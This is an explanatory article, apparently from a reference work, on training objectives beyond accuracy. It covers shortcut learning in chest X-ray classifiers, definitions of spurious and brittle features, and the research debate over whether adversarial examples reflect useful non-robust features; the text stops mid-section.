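# Training objectives beyond accuracy for models that generalise to new tasks

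## Accuracy as a training objective

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning procedure minimises or maximises when fitting a model to data. For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, the usual objective rewards correct answers on a fixed set of examples, regardless of how the model reaches them. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, all of which modify this objective, mostly in the hope of producing models that keep working when the data change or that provide a good starting point for tasks not anticipated during training. These alternatives have drawbacks, and researchers still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh them.

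### How a classifier learns from examples

Suppose a hospital wants software that estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. The developers collect scans and label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", typically using the radiologist's written report. A scan and its label together are one example. The model is a function that turns the pixels of a scan into a probability of pneumonia. It contains many adjustable numbers (about seven million in the pneumonia classifier described below), and training adjusts them so that the probabilities fit the labels better.

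A loss measures how far a model is from doing its task well. The simplest loss for accuracy is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It is hard to train with because a tiny change to one of the model's parameters usually changes no answers, so the loss stays flat and there is no way to tell which direction to adjust. Practitioners therefore use a smooth substitute, most often cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 for a confident mistake, where it is 0.1. Reducing cross-entropy generally reduces the number of errors too, which is why people speak loosely of training "for accuracy".

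With $N$ examples, where $x_i$ is a scan, $y_i$ its label, $h$ the model and $\ell$ the loss, the average loss is

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the smallest average loss on the training examples, which is essentially the definition in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021). The "risk" is the expected loss over the whole population of scans that the examples came from. Most of those scans have never been collected, so ERM uses the sample average instead. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, credits this substitution to an early proposal by Highleyman and traces modern machine learning to it.

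The formula does not refer to the internal workings of $h$. As *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) points out, risk minimisation treats two models as interchangeable if they behave identically on inputs from the population, even if they differ on other inputs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism by looking at the training data, using the example of a classifier that has to separate landbirds from waterbirds. The classifier receives pictures and labels, but no information about what makes a bird one or the other. If most waterbirds in the pictures appear in front of water, the classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird.

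### What a held-out test set measures

A model with millions of adjustable numbers could memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some examples back for testing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assigned 70% of the patients at two of their hospitals to training, 10% to tuning (choosing settings and deciding when to stop) and 20% to a final test. They split by patient so that no one's scans could appear in more than one set.

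If the training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on further examples from that distribution. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that this is because every correlation that held in training reappears in the test data. A model that memorised the training examples will therefore fail the test, but one that relies on a correlation peculiar to this collection of data will pass.

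In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location. Shape would also have worked on the original layout, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test set with that layout, however large, could have shown which of these rules the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails on other kinds of data.

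### Three demands that share the word "generalisation"

People say a model generalises when it does well on something it has not seen, and they use the word for at least three different achievements.

The weakest form of generalisation is success on new examples of the same kind, such as scans taken next month at the same hospitals on the same machines. A held-out test set measures this form.

Distribution shift is harder. The task, such as detecting pneumonia, stays the same, but the inputs or their relationship to the labels change. For example, the scans may come from another country or a different make of scanner. The original test score doesn't guarantee how well the model will perform in the new setting, which can be measured only with data from that setting.

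A new task has new labels, as when someone adapts a pneumonia detector to detect collapsed lungs, or a classifier of holiday photographs to read X-rays. The old classifier's accuracy is not defined on these labels. The network helps with the new task only if its features, the intermediate functions of the input that it computes, are useful there.

There are two common ways to find out. Fine-tuning continues the training of all or part of the network on the new task. Zech and colleagues built their pneumonia classifier by fine-tuning a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large database of ordinary photographs. Fixed-feature transfer leaves the network unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its internal features. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used this method on MedCLIP,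 a model pre-trained on medical images and text. They froze its image network and trained 17 linear classifiers attached at successive depths.

The final classifier was good at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, but its probabilities did not match the true rates of disease. The way confidence rose through the layers also suggested to the team that the frozen features carry shortcuts, such as the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. This evidence is only suggestive. The team looked at five images, and three were labelled "no drain" but plainly had one. Still, the set-up shows why the first training objective matters for later tasks, because a new classifier trained on frozen features can only reweight what the earlier training produced.

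### The pneumonia classifier and the metal token

Zech and colleagues reported the best-known case of a model with a high test score producing disappointing results at a new hospital. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the decision threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

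A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans together had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana scans. Part of the explanation is that the hospital strongly predicts the label, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH scans. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

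Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the test scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced its answers highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field of view to mark left and right.

Later accounts have exaggerated this finding. Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia classifier had learned to identify hospitals, for instance by the token, and so predicted well without learning much about pneumonia. Members of the same team wrote in *Shortcuts*, a popular version in The Gradient, that the classifier looked only at token types. Zech and colleagues did not show that, because their heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, not from the pneumonia classifier. The token was also unnecessary for identifying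 the source, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

The pneumonia classifier seems to have learned something besides how to identify the hospital. A mark that identifies the hospital can't help rank patients within it, yet the jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, close to those of networks trained on each hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750).

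A less famous experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. Zech and colleagues drew training cohorts of 10,000 patients from each of the two sources, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC on Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
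| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did on the ordinary test and the wider the gap to Indiana. In the balanced cohort the gap all but disappeared. (Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia scans, so its column is imprecise. The gap between the columns is solid in the four unbalanced cohorts; the apparent decline within the Indiana column is less certain.)

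The problem remains even when a model is used at only one hospital. Another network identified, without error, whether portable scans at Mount Sinai came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. These departments used scanners from different manufacturers and also had different pneumonia rates.

A move to a new hospital does not always lower the score, though. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of the same design on NIH scans and tested it on several chest findings elsewhere. Its average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi, where panels of five radiologists had supplied cleaner labels. (The NIH figures differ because each comparison covers the findings that the two sites share.)

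The decision thresholds transferred much less well than the rankings. With the threshold set at NIH, the network detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs there but under 1% at Stanford, even though it still ranked the Stanford patients well. AUC alone would not have revealed this failure, because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

### An invented example with two hospitals

In a hypothetical dataset, Hospital A and Hospital B each supply 500 scans, with the hospital's own mark printed in the corner. At Hospital A, 450 of the patients have pneumonia (90%), compared with 50 at Hospital B (10%).

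A rule that reads only the hospital's mark on each scan, answering "pneumonia" for Hospital A and "no pneumonia" for Hospital B, is right on 450 scans from each hospital. That is 900 out of 1,000, or 90% accuracy, and the rule would score the same on a held-out test set with the same mix of scans. At Hospital C, half the patients have pneumonia and the scans carry a mark that the rule doesn't cover. The rule can only give a default answer there, and either answer would be right half the time.

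Suppose a competing rule uses the lungs and is right for 80% of both sick and healthy patients at any hospital. It would be much more accurate at C than the rule based on the mark. But it gets 800 training scans right, fewer than the mark rule does, so training for accuracy favours the mark rule.

No rule that combines the mark with the appearance of the lungs is more accurate than using the mark alone. At Hospital A, the lungs look clear in 40 of the 50 healthy patients but also in 90 of the 450 sick ones, so letting clear lungs overrule the mark would correct 40 errors and introduce 90. The same holds in reverse at Hospital B.

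Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy also rewards better probabilities. The average loss is 0.325 using the mark alone and 0.252 using the mark and lungs together, so training with cross-entropy encourages a network to learn about lungs. But using the lungs alone gives a loss of 0.500, so the mark is still a much more valuable signal, and a model that depends on it will perform poorly at Hospital C.

Measuring worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a rule does worst, would have exposed the problem before anyone tried the rule at hospital C. If the 1,000 patients are divided into four groups by hospital and diagnosis, the mark-reading rule is wrong about every healthy patient at A and every sick patient at B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The lung-reading rule scores 80% in all four groups. However, someone has to think of dividing the patients by hospital, and they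 would have no reason to do so from the average loss alone.

Most people would call the mark a spurious feature and the lungs the real subject of the task. But that judgement isn't in the scans, the labels or the formula for the average loss, and by that loss the mark-reading rule is the better model. A developer who prefers a model that reads the lungs has to express that preference somewhere, and one place to do so is a training objective that includes something besides accuracy.

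## What makes a feature brittle, spurious or irrelevant

The hospital's mark has three faults as a sign of pneumonia. Someone could alter it without changing the picture of the lungs, it stops working at Hospital C, and it has nothing to do with pneumonia, even at Hospitals A and B, where it works very well. Researchers call features with these faults "brittle", "spurious" or "irrelevant", often loosely, but a feature can have one fault without the others. Anyone designing a training objective to discourage bad features has to choose which fault to penalise.

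### Useful features and brittle ones

The first fault has a formal definition, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In their framework a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, whether or not a person could name what it measures. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, for instance pneumonia or no pneumonia. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that multiplying a feature by ten doesn't make it look ten times as good. A feature is then $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

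$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that the examples come from. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means the feature usually indicates the right label. The average can't exceed 1.

In the invented data from two hospitals, let a feature be $+1$ for Hospital A's mark and $-1$ for Hospital B's. It agrees with the label on 90% of the scans and disagrees on 10%, so its usefulness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. A feature based on the lungs that agrees with the label on 80% of the scans has a usefulness of 0.6.

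A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma.$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the input and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes allowed for that input. The infimum, $\inf$, is effectively a minimum, so the average is taken after making the most damaging allowed change to each example. A useful feature is brittle ("non-robust" in the paper) if this average is below zero, meaning that allowed changes can reverse the feature's link to the label.

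Whether a feature is brittle depends on $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes, which the definition leaves open. If an adversary may repaint only the corner of a scan, it can make the mark wrong every time but can't affect the lung feature. If it may instead brighten or darken each pixel by an amount too small to notice, a boldly printed mark stays readable, but the lung feature may fail. If the lung feature depends on a faint haze, and the allowed changes can flip half of its right answers, it ends up right on 40% of the scans and wrong on 60%.

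| Feature | Usefulness | Worst case, corner repainted | Worst case, tiny pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's mark | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Appearance of the lungs | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Under the second set of changes, the mark is robust and the lungs are brittle, even though a doctor would look at the lungs. Brittleness is precisely defined once a person has chosen $\Delta$. Ilyas and colleagues similarly call vulnerability to adversarial examples a human-centric phenomenon. Ordinary training favours features only for their usefulness, and their experiments with altered image datasets suggest that networks rely on brittle ones.

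They also concede that the definition doesn't quite match the intuition behind it. Suppose a robust feature $r$ always equals the label, and a random $\pm1$ quantity $n$ is unrelated to the label but an adversary can set it at will. The combination $(r+3n)/\sqrt{10}$ has a usefulness of about 0.32, which falls to about −0.63 in the worst case, when the adversary sets $n$ to oppose the label. The combination therefore counts as a useful brittle feature, even though all its usefulness comes from $r$. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation, since classifiers that learned from them would not have generalised.

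### Four meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, for example because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else, as Bell and Wang (2024) found in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*. They surveyed 200 papers, selected 65 for close analysis, and sorted the reasons that researchers gave for objecting to a correlation. Four reasons kept recurring:

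- the feature is not relevant to the task;
- its link to the label does not generalise to unseen data;
- a human doing the task would not use it;
- using it causes harm.

The hospital's mark fails on all four counts, so it is a poor example for telling them apart, and Bell and Wang offer better ones. The phase of the moon determines both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness doesn't affect the tides, so a statistician would call the correlation between them spurious. But a model that predicted tidal range from moonlight might still do reasonably well, because the relationship is stable.

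Abusive online comments mention minority groups unusually often. That correlation is stable enough to generalise, but a filter that uses it will penalise innocent comments containing the word "gay". Features that match human judgement can also be harmful, since a program that screens job applications might faithfully copy the prejudices of human recruiters. A developer who hopes to outperform doctors can't reasonably reject every feature that doctors don't use.

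Each meaning also depends on information that the training data don't contain, so someone has to specify which distributions matter. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation has to hold under every possible distribution, then all correlations are spurious, because some distribution will always break them.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on how the task is meant to be solved. Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature outside the relevant set, where "relevant" means relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The water behind a waterbird is spurious if the intention is to sort birds by their own characteristics, but if the intention is to sort them by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's characteristics become spurious. More careful sampling could remove an accidental link, such as a photographer's signature that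 appears only on pictures of waterbirds, but it won't settle whether the water is relevant, because waterbirds really do spend more time on water.

A definition based only on the training data avoids these judgements, but it classes too many features as spurious. *UNMASK* (2026), which is about text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the label's probability in the training data. By that standard, clouded lungs would be a spurious sign of pneumonia. *UNMASK* then tests which of these attributes a model relies on, but that test would still flag clouded lungs in a good model, which should rely on them.

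Giving each fault its own name is clearer. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but doesn't predict it, or predicts it differently, where people will use the model. A core feature predicts the label in the same way wherever people intend to use the model. An irrelevant feature is one that people judge not to belong to the task, even if it predicts the label everywhere. Moonlight can therefore be a core feature for forecasting tides even if someone thinks it is irrelevant.

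### A mutation and its usual companion

Cancer pathology is a harder case because the questionable feature is a real biological property of the tumour. Several groups have trained models to predict a tumour's genetic changes, such as mutations in the BRAF gene, from stained tissue slides, which are much cheaper than sequencing. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up in short repeated sequences. MSI changes how the tumour looks under a microscope, so a model can estimate whether BRAF is mutated by recognising MSI.

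The University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026) describes a study of this problem by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and their Warwick colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The team used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. They compared leading models' accuracy across all patients with their accuracy within groups that shared a correlated trait, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially within the groups. On some tasks the models scored just over 80% overall, while predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, scored about 75%.

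The fall happens because signs of MSI can't help rank patients who all have MSI, just as a hospital's mark can't help rank patients within that hospital.

Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*. They trained a model on slides from 731 patients to predict many genetic changes at once and tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts. The AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among patients without MSI, the AUCs for individual mutations were only about 0.60 to 0.70, so the model had learned only a little about the mutations themselves. Only 39 of these patients had a BRAF mutation. Removing MSI from the training targets barely changed the AUC for BRAF, which was 0.82 instead of 0.83 in one cohort. The visible signs of MSI, such as mucus and dense clusters of immune cells,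 were still in the images.

The Warwick team calls this kind of prediction a shortcut, but Gustav and colleagues describe the appearance associated with MSI as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". Their view has some merit, since the signs are in the tumour itself and the model worked on patients from new cohorts.

However, the two groups disagree more about words than about practice. Gustav and colleagues propose such models for cheap pre-screening, and the Warwick release also lists screening and triage as possible uses, though it rules out replacing molecular tests with the models. The appearance of MSI is a core feature for screening a mixed group of patients, because it is a serviceable guide to BRAF as long as the two keep occurring together. It is spurious for a patient whose MSI status is already known, because it then adds almost nothing.

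Doctors have also used the correlation in the opposite direction. *Artificial Intelligence for Histology-Based Detection of Microsatellite Instability*, a review, describes a Japanese study of more than 3,000 patients that combined BRAF mutation with other factors in a score to predict MSI. The score had an AUC of 0.856, but at the proposed threshold it missed about a quarter of the MSI tumours.

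### Texture, sex and age

Texture once seemed like an obvious feature to remove from images. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues created images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard models for images, mostly classified them by texture. Other researchers later developed training methods that suppress texture.

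That finding is now in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the blended pictures had the texture all over the background as well as on the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Instead of setting the cues against each other, they weakened one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Twenty human participants kept 98% and 76%. A network of the same design kept 62% after shuffling when its developers had used a more modern training recipe. (Smoothing and shuffling are imperfect tools, since neither removes its target completely.)

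The original pictures also seem hard to interpret. When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested them on people for *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a correct measurement of texture bias wouldn't show that texture is a bad feature. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images rely on texture much more than networks trained on ordinary photographs do. This reliance is plausibly appropriate, because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline. An objective that penalised reliance on texture might therefore help a classifier of household objects but harm a land-use classifier.

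A patient's sex or age is hard to classify because it may be a shortcut or legitimate evidence. The Japanese score for MSI included female sex because MSI was more common in women. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists demographic proxies as a source of shortcuts, alongside the identity of the scanner. But *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* notes that age may be causally linked to the condition being diagnosed, in which case some use of it is legitimate. Whether using such an attribute is fair to patients is a separate question. The same study found that how strongly a model encodes the attribute is a poor measure of how much its predictions depend on it.

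### What decides that a feature should not count

Accuracy on the training distribution can't determine whether a feature is core or spurious. Suppose two developers have identical training data from Hospitals A and B, but one will use the model at those hospitals with the same mix of patients and the other will use it at Hospital C. The mark is a core feature for the first developer and a spurious one for the second. Any quantity computed from the training data alone is the same for both, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

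A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same pattern as the unbalanced cohorts of Zech and colleagues, with colour in place of the hospital. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training but, by design, only 2% of the time in the test. A model trained with ordinary ERM was nearly 99% accurate in training and 14% accurate in the test, while a predictor that used only shape was about 85% accurate on both. If colour had kept its link to the label, the model that used it would have beaten the one that ignored it.

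Data from the deployment setting can decide whether a feature is spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a short proof for squared error. Let $h$ be the model's prediction and $\bar h$ the same prediction averaged over the spurious feature while the core features stay fixed. Then, with every average taken over deployment data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h-y)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)^2\big].$$

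The last term measures how much the spurious feature changes the prediction. It is never negative, so removing the dependence cannot increase the error. The proof requires that the spurious feature carry no further information about $y$ at deployment once the core features are known. That condition holds at Hospital C but not at Hospitals A and B, where the mark and the lungs together predict $y$ better than the lungs alone.

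Developers often have no deployment data when they train a model, and a causal model can partly substitute for it. If pneumonia clouds the lungs by the same mechanism everywhere, while each hospital chooses its own marks for its scans, then only the link between pneumonia and clouded lungs should hold at a new hospital. But the causal test must be worded carefully. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how to locate concepts inside a network, treats a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Applied literally to diagnosis, that definition would exclude clouded lungs, because they are an effect of pneumonia and not a requirement for having it. It is more useful to ask which links would survive the changes that people expect. Bell and Wang note that the true causal structure is almost always unknown, and that training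 data are a snapshot taken without the interventions that could reveal it.

People therefore make judgements early, when they choose the deployment setting, the allowed changes or the causal assumptions. These judgements can be wrong about what predicts well. For example, a general preference for shape over texture would be wrong for satellite images. Deployment data can correct such mistakes, but they can't settle whether a comment filter should use a reliable correlation that penalises harmless mentions of minorities, because the objection to using it applies even if the predictions are accurate.

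## The argument that accuracy rewards any predictive pattern

An invented example with two hospitals shows only that training for accuracy can favour a bad feature. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether it does so in ordinary datasets, at least for brittle features, and their answer amounts to a general argument against accuracy as the sole objective. It has four premises:

1. Training selects a model with low loss.
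2. The loss ranks features only by how well they predict the label.
3. Ordinary data contain predictive features that are brittle or irrelevant.
4. Networks find these features and use them.

If all four hold, a model trained only for accuracy will rely on brittle or irrelevant features unless something in its training discourages it. Ilyas and colleagues draw this conclusion for brittle features, and add that explanations of a model will make sense to people only if training builds in human assumptions. The same reasoning applies to irrelevant features, though the evidence for those comes from cases like the unbalanced cohorts that Zech and colleagues studied.

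### How the loss credits a feature

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the premise about ranking with the simplest loss they can write down. The classifier adds up its features $f(x)$, each multiplied by a weight $w_f$, and answers with the sign of the total. The loss is minus the average agreement between that total and the label. When the two labels are equally common, it reduces to

$$-\sum_f w_f\,\rho(f),$$

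where $\rho(f)$ is the feature's usefulness. In the two-hospital data that was 0.8 for the mark and 0.6 for the lungs, so the loss is $-(0.8\,w_{\text{mark}}+0.6\,w_{\text{lungs}})$. Putting more weight on either feature lowers it. If the squares of the weights have to add up to one, the best weights are 0.8 for the mark and 0.6 for the lungs. Nothing else about the features enters the calculation, such as whether a small change could reverse them or whether a doctor would accept them as evidence.

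In practice, people train with cross-entropy loss. An example that the network already gets right with high confidence adds almost nothing to this loss, so learning a second feature that predicts the same answer reduces it very little. How much a feature reduces the loss therefore depends on which features the network learned before it, and the premise about ranking is true only with that qualification.

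### Photographs rebuilt from robust features

The evidence that ordinary data contain useful brittle features comes from adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker takes a photograph of a dog and computes how a slight change in each pixel would affect the classifier's probability for "cat". The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats both steps while keeping the total change below a small limit. The classifier eventually assigns a high probability to "cat", although a person still sees the same dog.

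Researchers had mostly explained such failures as aberrations caused by the very large number of pixels or by chance patterns in a finite training set. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the nudges alter features that people can't see but that help recognise cats in photographs. If so, it should be possible to separate these features from the robust ones and train a network on each kind alone.

For the robust features, they began with a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which each image is replaced by a version with the worst small change. The network's last internal layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and its answer depends only on that list. For each training image $x$, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels to minimise $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|$, where $x_r$ is the adjusted image, so that the robust network processed $x_r$ in nearly the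 same way as $x$ at that layer. They then gave $x_r$ the label of $x$. Because the starting image was chosen without regard to that label, features that the robust network does not use should carry little or no information about the label.

An ordinary network trained with standard methods on this "robustified" dataset did well on the original test photographs and withstood some attacks. As a control, the team rebuilt the dataset from the features of an ordinary network, and training on it gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. The training procedure was the same both times, so the difference in robustness must have come from the features available in the data.

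In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They tested attacks that could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 3 or up to 8.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Changes up to 3 | Changes up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
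| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on data rebuilt from an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on data rebuilt from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Against the weaker attack, the robustified data gave about half the robustness of adversarial training. Against the stronger one they gave essentially none.

Crawford and colleagues explain this gap by arguing that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will compute from it, because features depend on how the network processes the input as well as on the input itself. Some researchers had instead taken the gap as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a model robust. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the dataset a second time, using the network that had learned from the robustified photographs, the new pictures resembled those rebuilt from an ordinary network. So that network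 had gone back to brittle features, which the robustified photographs still contained. This supports the premise that networks find brittle features, even in data designed to exclude them, but it also means that the data and the loss together don't determine what a network learns.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

The main evidence that brittle features are useful by themselves comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and picked a new class, such as "cat". They altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then stored the result with the label "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, it looked to a person like normal photographs with wrong labels.

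They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on the unaltered test photographs with their correct labels. If the alterations had been noise that happened to mislead one network, the new network could not have learned anything about real cats from them, and it would have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing.

In one version, the team picked a new label at random for each photograph. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into broader classes.

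| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The scores under the fixed rule are lower, but they are stronger evidence that the network learned the imperceptible pattern. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a dog's appearance reliably predicts that label. A network that learned only this visible pattern would call every dog in the test set a cat, mislabel every other class in the same way, and score close to zero. The network that scored 43.7% must often have followed the imperceptible pattern even though the visible one indicated a different label.

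If many networks learn the same brittle features, that would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the photographs relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned more from these photographs were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original network.

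Together these experiments strongly support the last two premises for brittle features, but they don't show that the same features cause failures at a new hospital. An attacker deliberately chooses changes that fool the classifier, whereas the changes a new scanner makes to images aren't designed to do so. A feature may remain predictive under one kind of change but not the other.

### Leaked features and bugs

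In 2019 the online journal Distill published a discussion of the paper, and two of the comments in it bear directly on the argument.

Gabriel Goh objected that robust features might leak into the relabelled photographs. An attack that pushes a dog towards "cat" could add a faint trace of a robust feature, perhaps the outline of a cat's ears. When the new labels are random, no other visible feature predicts them, so the network could learn from even a trace of something that a person could in principle see. Goh devised a way to measure this leakage and found that it accounts for some test accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point but describe the amount as small.

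The fixed rule is a better reply to the leakage objection than the size of the leak. The dog in a photograph is far more visible than any trace of cat, and under the fixed rule, relying on the dog leads to the wrong answer on the test set. Leakage therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the 43.7% result, although it may have inflated the 63.3%.

Preetum Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples are simply bugs. He designed an attack that alters pictures so that they fool the target network, while a group of other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting values, still gives the right answer. A new network trained on these pictures learns almost nothing about real photographs. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, networks trained on pictures from ordinary attacks reached test accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with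 the fixed rule. Those trained on pictures from Nakkiran's attack reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed brittle features were the only source of vulnerability. Their argument requires that useful brittle features exist and that networks use them, and Nakkiran's examples don't contradict either claim. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open how much of the vulnerability a different objective could remove by discouraging brittle features, since some of the vulnerability may have nothing to do with features.

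Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportions. They made adversarial examples for one network and checked how far each one shifted the answers of four others that differed only in their random starting values. A score of 0 means that the other networks' answers don't move, and 1 means that they move as far as they would between natural photographs from the two classes. When the attacker could change pixel values by at most 1, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1, which suggests bugs. The share was 39.6% for changes up to 3, 14.5% up to 5, and 0.2% up to 8.

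The weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs, and stronger ones mostly exploit features. The two kinds also respond differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. Afterwards, the network still gave ordinary adversarial pictures (here with changes up to 16) their false label 95.1% of the time, but it returned to the right answer for 85.7% of the pictures made by Nakkiran's method.

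The measurement depends on separately trained networks learning the same features. If one network found a brittle feature that the other four missed, an attack using that feature would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

### Predictive patterns that networks pass over

Ilyas and colleagues write that classifiers "tend to use *any* available signal". Taken literally, this is too strong, because networks also fail to use some signals that would help them.

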